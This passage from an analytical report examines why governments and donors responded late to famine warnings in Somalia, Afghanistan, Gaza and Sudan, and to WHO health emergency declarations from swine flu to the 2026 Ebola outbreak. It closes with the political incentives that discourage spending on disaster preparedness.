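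FEWS NET issued a specific famine warning in March 2011, according to its paper *When early warning is not enough*. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) reports that the network warned famine was possible if the rains due from April to June also failed, which they did. Analysts issued further alerts in May and June. On 20 July the UN declared famine in two areas, and by early September it had added four more. In the eleven months before the declaration, the two warning bodies had produced 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors.

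Funding for the UN's Somalia appeal stayed almost flat through these months, then rose from $309 million on the day of the famine declaration to $625 million a month later. Aid agencies had not raised the amount they were asking for, so a donor who looked only at the appeal would have seen no sign that the situation was getting worse. Seal and Bailey (2013) report in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that the agencies thought a larger appeal was politically unrealistic given donors' policies.

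Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, estimated that the emergency caused about 258,000 excess deaths, just over half of them among children under five. According to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*, deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before aid did. From May to August 2011, there were about 30,000 deaths a month, according to UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013). At that rate, some 80,000 people died between the start of May and the famine declaration on 20 July. *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis experienced the crisis, concludes that the death rate had probably peaked by then.

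Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the United States classes as a terrorist organisation, controlled the worst-hit areas. American law made it a crime to give the group money or goods, and aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached it. Funding for the south fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States gave less. The WFP, the main food aid agency, left in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and a UN report that armed groups were diverting food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. The International Committee of the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and some Islamic charities could still work in the area, with restrictions.

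Seal and Bailey argue that agencies can respond to a warning in time only if they have staff in the area, access to the people in need, enough money, the capacity to run programmes and protection from prosecution. Agencies in southern Somalia had serious problems with all five. Most of these problems existed before the first drought warning, and better forecasts would not have solved any of them.

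Counter-terrorism rules explain only part of the delay. The same drought hit Kenya and Ethiopia, where al-Shabaab was not in charge, and the response to accurate warnings was also late there. Bailey reports that agencies in Kenya held back partly because they hoped the next rains would improve matters. One donor official told him that a FEWS NET warning in February 2011 was "not useful to unlock resources". An early-warning provider recalled that "all donors were interested in was total mortality", which is a trailing indicator.

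Warning fatigue may also have played a part. One humanitarian worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year." But fatigue alone does not easily explain why donors doubled their funding within a month of the famine declaration.

Responding late also cost more than acting early. Bailey cites a study for the British government that estimated the cost of one late emergency response in southern Ethiopia at about $1.6 billion, and of early action at $209 million. By the cost-loss rule, early action there would save money at any probability of crisis above 13 per cent, even without counting the value of lives saved. For Wajir, a district in Kenya, the estimates were $257 million for a late response and $85 million for early action, which gives a threshold of 33 per cent. Both thresholds assume that early action would make the emergency response unnecessary.

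### The Somali droughts of 2017 and 2022

Donors acted much faster in 2017. After analysts projected famine in Somalia that January, funding rose from $202 million in the previous four months to $570 million in the next four. Much of the increase came from Britain. Refugees International's *We Were Warned* credits a "no regret" approach across the region. Donors accepted that some of the money might prove unnecessary, did not wait for a famine declaration, and at key moments relied on staff in the field instead of slow decisions from headquarters.

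The next drought had a longer build-up and a slower response. Community Jameel's *Dangerous Delay 2* traces the warnings to 2020, when spring rains in southern Somalia were poor and FEWS NET projected two more bad seasons. After more than a year of warnings, Refugees International complained that aid still fell short of the need. Large sums arrived only in 2022, when funding for Somalia reached $1.1 billion in the four months from April, mainly because of one American grant. Analysts projected famine later that year, but the UN never declared one.

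Somalia avoided famine in the droughts of 2017 and 2022, but many people still died. Researchers working with Somalia's health ministry, the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated about 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 alone, roughly a sixth of the toll of 2010–12. Around half of the deaths in 2022 were among young children. The late response of 2022 would look as successful as the early one of 2017 if the only measure were whether a famine occurred.

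### Funding before and after sixteen warnings

During the 2022 drought, aid officials and journalists called for a famine declaration in Somalia because they believed it would release money. Maxwell, Day and Hailey tested that belief in a Feinstein International Center brief. They took sixteen official statements about famine or extreme hunger and compared funding for the country concerned in the four months before each statement with funding in the month of the statement and the three months after.

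| Country and date | Statement | Before ($ million) | After ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, July 2011 | Famine | 94 | 1,028 | +1,000% |
| Nigeria, November 2016 | Famine likely (in hindsight) | 214 | 311 | +45% |
| South Sudan, February 2017 | Famine | 343 | 495 | +45% |
| South Sudan, December 2020 | Famine likely | 249 | 197 | −21% |
| South Sudan, February 2016 | Risk of famine | 264 | 541 | +105% |
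| South Sudan, May 2017 | Risk of famine | 432 | 400 | −7% |
| Madagascar, July 2021 | Risk of famine | 70 | 47 | −33% |
| Ethiopia, July 2021 | Risk of famine | 737 | 588 | −20% |
| Somalia, April 2022 | Risk of famine | 366 | 1,107 | +202% |
| Somalia, January 2017 | Famine projected | 202 | 570 | +182% |
| South Sudan, December 2017 | Famine projected | 286 | 284 | −1% |
| Somalia, August 2022 | Famine projected | 1,107 | 431 | −61% |
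| South Sudan, May 2016 | Some people in Phase 5 | 455 | 311 | −32% |
| Yemen, November 2017 | Some people in Phase 5 | 968 | 691 | −29% |
| Ethiopia, December 2017 | Some people in Phase 5 | 487 | 296 | −39% |
| Yemen, March 2022 | Some people in Phase 5 | 342 | 950 | +177% |

Excluding Somalia in 2011, funding fell or stayed flat in nine of the fifteen cases. It at least doubled in four: South Sudan in February 2016, Somalia in January 2017 and April 2022, and Yemen in March 2022. None of those statements declared a famine.

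The tenfold rise in 2011 is also weaker evidence than it seems that declarations bring in aid, because some of the increase would probably have come anyway. Counter-terrorism rules had been holding back American money, and after months of negotiation officials found a legal way around them at about the time of the declaration.

The Somali figures for 2022 are misleading in a different way. The American grant appears in the records for May, soon after the April statement, but Maxwell and colleagues learned that it was based on internal warnings from FEWS NET going back to late 2021. The grant also explains the 61 per cent fall after the August projection, because donors had already paid.

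The comparison also does not adjust for the time of year, although donors work to annual budgets. Four months is too short to catch a slow response. Funding for Madagascar, for example, fell after the July 2021 warning but rose substantially the following year. National totals do not show when agencies move money within a country, as they did in South Sudan in 2017. Nobody knows what donors would have given without the warnings, so a fall in funding does not prove that a warning had no effect.

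Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a simple account of crisis fatigue. Somalia has had one of the longest emergencies, yet donors responded more strongly to warnings there than anywhere else in the table.

### Emergency alerts in Afghanistan

*Hearing the Alarm* (Kim, 2026) examines aid within one country, Afghanistan. Chungmann Kim, who also worked on the undercounting study, searched the descriptions of aid payments from 2017 to 2022 for the names of the country's 34 provinces. He then tested whether a province received more aid after it first moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4. Phase 3 was too common to be a useful signal, since 88 per cent of classifications were at that level or above.

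Kim used difference-in-differences. Suppose aid to a province rises by $400,000 after an alert, while aid to provinces without one rises by $100,000 over the same months. Kim would attribute the remaining $300,000 to the alert. This is valid only if aid to both groups would have changed by the same amount without the alert. Kim could not observe that directly, but found no difference in trend between the groups in the ten months before an alert. Nineteen provinces reached Phase 4 during the period and fifteen never did.

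Aid rose only briefly after the alerts. The extra aid peaked in the second month after the move to Phase 4, at between $540,000 and $730,000 per province depending on the version of the analysis, and was close to zero by the third month. Kim found no similar increase after surges in conflict deaths, food prices or drought, which suggests that donors were responding to the alert itself.

The estimates are imprecise because there are only 34 provinces. Most of the effect seems to come from alerts after May 2021, when the Taliban began the offensive that brought them to power. The economy then collapsed and foreign aid changed abruptly, so the provinces that reached Phase 4 may have received more aid for reasons other than the alerts.

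Over the first three months, the increase in aid came to between $819,000 and $1.1 million per province. An average of about 107,000 more people per province had entered Phase 4, so the extra aid was worth $7.64 to $10.32 for each of them. At the daily food cost Kim gives, $2.94 per person, that would have bought each person about three days' food in three months. Kim compares the extra aid with a monthly food cost of $98 per person, but $2.94 a day comes to $88.20 over 30 days, a discrepancy that makes little difference to the result.

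A larger problem is that Kim could count only payments whose descriptions named a province. These made up 22 per cent of the records and about 5.5 per cent of the humanitarian money reported to the UN's tracking service. If the rest of the money had followed the alerts in the same way, aid would have risen by roughly $140 to $190 per person, or half to three-quarters of the cost of three months' food. There is no evidence that it did, but the true shortfall could be much smaller than Kim estimated. His finding that aid rose and soon faded is more reliable than his estimate of the shortfall.

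Kim's results are consistent with the national comparison. An alert can increase aid to one province while hardly changing the country's total, and 71 per cent of the aid he could trace came from existing budgets. He could not establish how much of the increase after an alert was new money.

### Gaza, Sudan and the loss of monitoring

The famines of 2025 show the limits of warning donors. The 2025 *Global Hunger Index* reports that analysts found famine in several parts of Sudan in 2024 and projected that half the population, 24.6 million people, would face acute hunger in the following months. The IPC's Famine Review Committee confirmed famine in Gaza governorate in August 2025 and in the Sudanese cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in November.

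In both Gaza and Sudan, parties to a war controlled whether food could get in. Israel blocked all supplies to Gaza for eleven weeks in the spring of 2025, and it rejected the famine finding. More food entered after a ceasefire in October, and by December analysts no longer classified any part of the territory as in famine. Sudan's army-led government withdrew from the IPC in December 2024, just before the IPC reported that famine was spreading. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, besieged El Fasher for more than a year before capturing it in October 2025. More donor money could not have ended the blockade or the siege, but governments with influence over the warring parties could have pressed them harder.

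The United States also interrupted its own warning system, FEWS NET, which went offline at the end of January 2025 after the new administration froze foreign aid. It resumed public reporting only around the middle of the year. The IPC continued to publish but lost one of its main sources of forecasts during those months.

Other monitoring also shrank. Of the 65 countries and territories selected for the main global count of food crises in 2025, 18 had no usable data, the lowest coverage in a decade, according to Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*. The reasons included restrictions on collecting or sharing data, lack of money, and the low priority authorities gave the work. By contrast, analysts completed 18 nutrition surveys in southern Somalia in July 2011, during a war.

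It is unclear how many people this leaves unmonitored. The World Bank's *Global hunger nears one billion as food security monitoring goes dark* gives the share as one in three people in crisis-affected areas. The Farming Portal article repeats that claim but also estimates that 44 million of 335 million people, or 13 per cent, were in countries without usable data. The two figures may use different definitions.

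The reported global number of hungry people can also fall because a country has dropped out of the count, even if hunger there is growing. A donor comparing one year with the next may mistake the missing data for an improvement.

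## World Health Organization alarms and what governments did after them

Donor governments have more reason to act on warnings about disease than on famine warnings, because an epidemic can reach their own citizens within weeks. Yet in 2020 many of them did little for more than a month after the World Health Organization raised the strongest alarm that international law then allowed.

### What a declaration obliges governments to do

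The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on disease control with 196 member states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* lists WHO's three criteria: the event is serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected; it has implications for health beyond the affected country; and it may need immediate international action. A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who makes the decision.

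The criteria leave room for judgement. In June 2019 the committee found that an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) did not meet all three, even though it had just killed people in neighbouring Uganda. By then WHO had received only $44 million of the $98 million it needed for the response. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC a month later, after the virus reached the city of Goma.

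Before WHO declares an international emergency, governments must maintain basic disease surveillance and report any possible emergency to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. After a declaration, they receive only advice, in the form of "temporary recommendations" that lapse after three months unless WHO renews them. A government that closes its borders against WHO's advice must explain why, but there is no penalty for doing so or for ignoring the declaration altogether.

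WHO's recommendations can be detailed. In *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee On the Epidemic of Ebola* (2026), Tedros advises the DRC to run an emergency centre under its head of state and to write a single national plan covering everything from contact tracing to safe burials. This advice does not come with automatic funding. Until 2025, a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) also had no levels, so WHO could not use it to signal that a danger was growing.

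### Swine flu, 2009

In 2009 WHO had a six-phase warning scale for influenza. Margaret Chan, then its director-general, declared a PHEIC over a new swine flu virus on 25 April, a week after the United States reported its first cases, and raised the warning to phase 6, the highest, on 11 June.

The phases measured how widely the virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. WHO described the pandemic as moderate on the day it declared phase 6, but phase 6 was the top of the scale and sounded like the worst case. Some governments had also signed vaccine contracts that took effect at that phase. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million and vaccinated less than a tenth of its population.

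Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, far fewer than officials had feared. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO and national governments of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money, and criticised WHO for hiding its advisers' links to drug companies. A review committee under the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of improper commercial influence, but it faulted WHO for using a needlessly complex pandemic alert scale that did not measure severity.

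The charge of a false alarm was only partly fair, because the pandemic WHO warned of did occur. Researchers estimated in 2012 that it had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, about fifteen times the confirmed count, because most victims were never tested. But ministers had paid for vaccine on the assumption that the disease would be severe, and the warning level did not measure severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with a looser scale and told countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

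### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Guinea had reported 49 cases of Ebola and 29 deaths. A week later Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic unprecedented because the cases were widely scattered, and a WHO spokesman publicly disagreed. In June the charity said the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared a PHEIC on 8 August, 138 days after the first announcement, when the affected countries had reported 932 deaths.

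The reasons for the delay became public in 2015. The Associated Press obtained internal emails from early June 2014 in which senior WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments, hurt their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An expert panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found that WHO was reluctant to challenge governments. Urgent warnings from staff either did not reach WHO's leaders or did not convince them.

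The worry about economic harm had some basis. Stocking's panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures beyond those WHO recommended. A declaration can therefore harm the country that reported the outbreak, which gives other countries a reason to report late. The panel proposed an intermediate alarm, which WHO could have sounded earlier and with less economic harm to the countries concerned.

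The 2014 delay is weak evidence for a false-alarm effect inside WHO. Commentators have often blamed it on the criticism of 2009, which is plausible, but the worries reported from the emails were mainly about the affected countries.

The world's response grew quickly after the declaration. In September the United States announced it would send up to 3,000 troops. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, and over 90 per cent of the reported deaths came after the declaration. An earlier declaration might have prevented many of them, but only if governments had responded to it as strongly as they later did.

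### The "lost month" of February 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China.

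WHO's members later asked for an independent review of what had gone wrong. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19*, published in May 2021, concluded that the declaration had taken too long. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reports that the panel thought the declaration could have come eight days earlier, but acknowledged that it had prompted little preparation. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's judgement that it was "glaringly obvious" that February 2020 was a lost month. Eight more days of warning would probably have made little difference to governments that let the whole of February pass.

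Some governments acted at once, but mainly at their borders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, the United States declared its own health emergency on 31 January and barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days. WHO had advised against travel restrictions. Because of a faulty test kit, American laboratories could test very few people until the end of February.

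On 11 March Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force, and much of Europe closed schools or locked down within two weeks. The word may have had more effect than the formal alarm, but hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed, and the Italian government had announced a national lockdown on 9 March.

### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

The British delay is unusually well documented because 166 witnesses gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) calls the response of the country's four governments "too little, too late" and attributes this partly to misleading assurances from the health department that the country was well prepared.

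According to Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, the four governments knew that up to 80 per cent of the population would be infected in a reasonable worst case. It had also become clear that the test-and-trace system was inadequate, but the governments did not speed up their response. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, in February, and that government activity slowed during the school half-term break. The government then let the Cheltenham horse-racing festival go ahead from 10 to 13 March.

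Johnson put some of the blame on his advisers. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reproduces a June 2020 message in which he asked why they had not made their anxieties public at the time. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who had pressed for urgent action since mid-January, partly agrees. He writes in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* that SAGE, the main scientific advisory group, did not convey the same urgency, to the despair of some of its members. Officials also debated whether the public would tire of restrictions that began too early.

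Poor advice and false confidence may explain much of the delay in the spring, but they do not explain the delay in the autumn, when the data were far better and scientists had predicted a second wave. Hallett found that each government had "ample warning" and called the repeated failings inexcusable. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. In England, ministers rejected a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September, and a longer one followed on 5 November. Ministers had already lived through one wave and knew what was coming, so it is more likely that they were unwilling to accept the immediate consequences of acting.

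### How many deaths the delay caused

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that a lockdown on 16 March, a week before the actual one, would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from a model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They estimated that acting a week earlier could have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the reduction could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

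Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the result. He wrote in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the summary should not have said that modelling had "established" the figure. He had also learned from Neil Ferguson, the Imperial scientist who gave the evidence, that the model moved two measures a week earlier, the lockdown and the voluntary advice of 16 March to isolate and keep apart.

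In the model, people began to keep apart on 9 March, so there were fewer infections when the lockdown began on the 16th. Without that week of voluntary measures, a lockdown on the same date would have started with more infections and probably saved fewer lives. The 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by acting a week late, and it cannot show how many of them were due to the timing of the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing stood because it rested on all the evidence and not just on one model.

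Other researchers doubt that the lockdown reversed the epidemic. The Independent describes an analysis by the statistician Simon Wood in which infections peaked around 19 to 21 March, before the lockdown began, and fell fastest around 24 to 26 March, just after it began. The lockdown may therefore still have helped. If voluntary measures caused most of the decline, the case for acting earlier becomes stronger, because those measures were cheaper and the government could have introduced them sooner. Hallett and Woolhouse both think earlier, milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

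### Countries that moved in January

Some governments did act sooner, which is the strongest evidence that others could have. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January, the day before it found its first case. South Korean health officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and approved the first test kit a week later. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths and South Korea about 900, or roughly 17 per million people. The United Kingdom had recorded more than 70,000, or about 1,100 per million.

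The Independent Panel saw such records as proof that the pandemic was preventable. According to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), the panel's evidence was the low death tolls in countries that acted immediately after the PHEIC declaration. But Taiwan and South Korea had started acting before the declaration, and Taiwan is not a WHO member, so both would probably have done much the same without it.

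The usual explanation is that earlier epidemics had prepared them. Taiwan had a serious outbreak of SARS, a related coronavirus, in 2003. In 2015, South Korea had 186 cases of MERS, another related coronavirus, and 38 people died. South Korea then changed its laws to let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency and let investigators trace contacts through phone and card records, and it used both powers in 2020.

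Canada is the obvious test of this explanation. SARS killed 44 people there in 2003, and the government set up a national public health agency in response. Canada nevertheless had more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020, over 400 per million. Its pandemic early warning system still scanned the news for outbreaks but had stopped issuing international alerts in 2019. Radio Canada International's *The world is unfit to prevent another pandemic* (2021) slightly overstates this change when it reports that Canada had dismantled the system. New Zealand, which had almost no experience of SARS, locked down before its first COVID-19 death and recorded 25 deaths in 2020.

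Past epidemics therefore seem to help when a government responds by passing laws, hiring staff and stocking supplies, and then maintains them. Geography also matters, since Taiwan and New Zealand are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed. Taiwan and South Korea are also close to China, so their officials had more reason than British officials to expect early infections. But Britain is an island too, and by February its advisers had good reason to expect the virus.

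### The "pandemic emergency" level

After COVID-19, governments agreed to add a level above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". They adopted the change on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely across several countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, disrupts society or the economy, and needs faster and stronger international action. For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. The Director-General can therefore declare one before hospitals fail, whereas an IPC famine classification requires evidence that people are already dying.

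The higher level adds few duties for governments. WHO still cannot order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or border closures, according to Particle News' *Revised WHO Health Rules Take Effect With New Pandemic Emergency Tier*. The amendments set up a mechanism to coordinate preparedness money, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. A separate Pandemic Agreement would tie more measures to the new level, including a share of manufacturers' vaccines for WHO to distribute, but countries have to ratify it before it takes effect, according to South Centre (2025). The United States and a few others rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty.

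The new level is above the old alarm, whereas Stocking's panel had asked for one below it. A higher level would not have helped in 2014, when WHO hesitated to sound any alarm. In 2020 it would have let Tedros formally raise the warning in March, but governments had already wasted February.

WHO has nonetheless become much quicker to declare a PHEIC. The DRC announced an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare form of Ebola, on 15 May 2026. dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reports that Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later, before the expert committee had met, and said the outbreak did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

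| Outbreak | First official report | PHEIC declared | Days between | Deaths reported by then | Later toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | About 60 (suspected) | About 18,500 confirmed |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 932 | Over 11,000 |
| Ebola, DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | About 1,700 | About 2,300 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 170 | Over 7 million reported |
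| Ebola, DRC | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | 80 (suspected) | Over 5,500 by November 2026 |

WHO's fast alarm in 2026 did not stop the Ebola epidemic in the DRC. Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reports more than 11,300 infections in six months, with cases and deaths rising about twice as fast as in the first half-year of the West African epidemic. Armed groups attacked health workers, staff went unpaid and supplies ran short. WHO found that Uganda's government had controlled the virus quickly, with no new cases between 16 July and late August. Both countries received the same alarm on the same day, but the DRC had a far larger outbreak, much of it in a war zone.

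The comparison also limits how much past experience can explain, since this is the DRC's seventeenth Ebola outbreak.

### Preparedness money after an outbreak

Funding for preparedness tends to rise after an outbreak and then fall. In November 2005, when bird flu was killing people in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. WHO later cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half, from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15, just before Ebola spread through West Africa. At the end of 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion for the Ebola response.

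The pattern repeated after COVID-19. The Independent Panel recommended a fund that would pay out $5 billion to $10 billion a year for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up at the World Bank in 2022, began with pledges of less than $2 billion in total.

Schraer (2025) reports in *The reason the next Ebola outbreak could 'spiral out of control'* that the United States cut roughly 80 per cent of its overseas aid that year, including teams that responded to outbreaks. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the American government's response to Ebola in 2014, told her in November 2025 that large outbreaks would get out of control as a result. The DRC was then about to end a smaller outbreak in a peaceful area, partly with capacity that American money had built, and the much larger outbreak began six months later.

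His warning now looks correct, but the cuts are only one possible cause of what followed. Doctors also had no approved vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo virus, and fighting kept health workers out of some areas. In late November, WHO (2026) called for better security and faster research, which address both problems.

Part of the fall in budgets is reasonable rather than a sign of crisis fatigue, because emergency spending should end when an emergency does. But governments also cut spending on laboratories, surveillance and trained staff, which has value only if it continues between outbreaks. In October 2026 UN members adopted a declaration that WHO (2026) welcomed as a strong reaffirmation of solidarity on pandemics, but such declarations cost far less than keeping laboratories open.

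### Bird flu warnings up to 2026

Warnings of a bird flu pandemic have continued for decades without one occurring. The H5N1 virus first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. Down To Earth's *Is H5N1 bird flu pandemic brewing?* gives WHO's count of 992 human cases, 476 of them fatal, from 2003 to early November 2025. The true death rate is probably lower, because mild cases often go unnoticed. The virus reached American dairy cattle in 2024 but has not spread steadily between people. In Gray's *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*, Jennifer Nuzzo, director of Brown University's Pandemic Center, says the virus has been at the top of scientists' list of pandemic worries for 25 years.

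Twenty-five years without an H5N1 pandemic is weak evidence that the warnings are wrong. If the chance of a pandemic were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 78 per cent chance of going 25 years without one. At 3 per cent a year, that chance would still be nearly 50 per cent.

Governments have responded very differently. Finland began offering bird flu vaccine to exposed workers in 2024, and the United Kingdom bought five million doses that December. The United States, which had the most infected cattle, scaled back its response in 2025. In May its health department cancelled about $766 million in contracts with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, saying the company's mRNA technology was under-tested. In July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ended its emergency response because human cases had fallen.

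By the cost-loss rule, a $766 million vaccine that would avoid $100 billion of losses is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above 0.8 per cent. A saving of $100 billion is modest for a disease that could shut down an economy. However, the department said it objected to the technology, and a government with that concern could have spent the money on another kind of vaccine.

In the Americas, 13 countries and territories reported 616 animal outbreaks of bird flu in 2026 up to 14 November, fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to Canal 12's *Riesgo de influenza por migración de aves silvestres* (2026). The United States confirmed four human cases, one of them fatal. Some infections may be missing from the count, as the United Farm Workers union wrote on social media that a surge in immigration enforcement had made many farm workers reluctant to contact public agencies. The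 agencies that tracked such threats had also lost staff and money, according to ScienceAlert's *The World Is Sleeping on Bird Flu, Expert Warns*, written in late 2025 by a researcher who studies failed warnings.

*WHO's H5N1 Alert Gains Urgency As India Battles Seasonal Flu Surge* (Debroy, 2026) reports that WHO urged Asian and Pacific countries in August 2026 to strengthen their preparations, when more than 150 specialists met to discuss how to turn surveillance data into faster decisions. WHO has never declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over H5N1. A virus that rarely passes between people may not meet the criteria, and by the time it clearly did, governments could have only weeks to prepare.

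## Why politicians and officials gain little from early action

A government pays for prevention immediately, but the benefit may come after its leaders have left office, and voters may not notice when prevention works. In the late 1990s, under President Bill Clinton, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. Supporters credited the programme, Project Impact, with limiting the damage when an earthquake struck the Seattle area in February 2001. By then George W. Bush was president, and his administration cancelled the programme on the day of the earthquake.

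Politicians can take credit for relief more easily than for early action. Relief arrives while the disaster is in the news, and people who receive a cheque know that the government has helped them.

### Disaster spending and American elections

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether this difference affects elections by comparing federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted crop compensation, grants to families and debris removal as relief, and flood control, emergency planning and training as preparedness. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote.

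The president's party did better in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's share of a county's vote, and nationally each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending did not significantly increase the party's vote share. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

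Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for shared benefits such as debris removal. They call the voters myopic, but this pattern suggests that the voters may simply have been grateful for the money. The data cannot show whether voters would also reward personal payments for prevention, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals.

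The timing of spending seems to explain less of voters' behaviour than one might expect. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes either, although a disaster may not have tested them before the election. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief spending over three years, so voters did not favour last-minute spending.

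*Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) points out that a disaster gives people new information about their leaders, and sensible voters may change their minds because of it. A swing in votes after a disaster therefore does not prove that voters are irrational.

Project Impact may be an exception to the general result. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed 1.9 points more favourably in participating counties than in others. The programme involved local businesses and community leaders, so people may have noticed it more than an ordinary flood-control grant. But FEMA chose where the programme ran, and those counties may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

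### How much preparedness saved

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the neglect of preparedness costs. They found that a county's disaster damage was 0.105 per cent lower for every 1 per cent more that the government had spent on preparedness there over the previous two election cycles. National damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 1 per cent increase in spending would have prevented about $49.4 million of it. The extra spending would have cost $6.7 million, which gives a saving per dollar of

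$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37.

That is the saving in a single election cycle, but a flood wall lasts longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed a 4 per cent annual interest rate and that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its effect each year. On those assumptions, the saving is worth about a third less with each four-year term, and the savings over all future terms add up to about $15.

The $15 estimate is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Its standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects the government had already chosen, and the next project would probably save less. The estimate may also be too high because it applies the percentage saving to damage in the whole country, although 65 per cent of the county records had no preparedness spending to increase. The case for spending more than $195 million a year does not depend on the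 exact number, since disasters were causing an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year.

### Support for prevention in surveys

Voters cannot reward prevention spending they have not heard of, so election results may not show whether they want it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. When respondents had to choose, 69 per cent prioritised prevention and 20 per cent relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

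Survey respondents also considered hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and others had refused. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

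These answers are about an imaginary politician with no opponent, whose record the researchers had just described. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at real votes, and found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that legislatures had called solely on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of the 11, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums called by state legislatures over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have reduced the rate to 73 per cent. Some of the votes also followed a disaster. California, for example, approved $4.1 billion for flood control the year after Hurricane Katrina.

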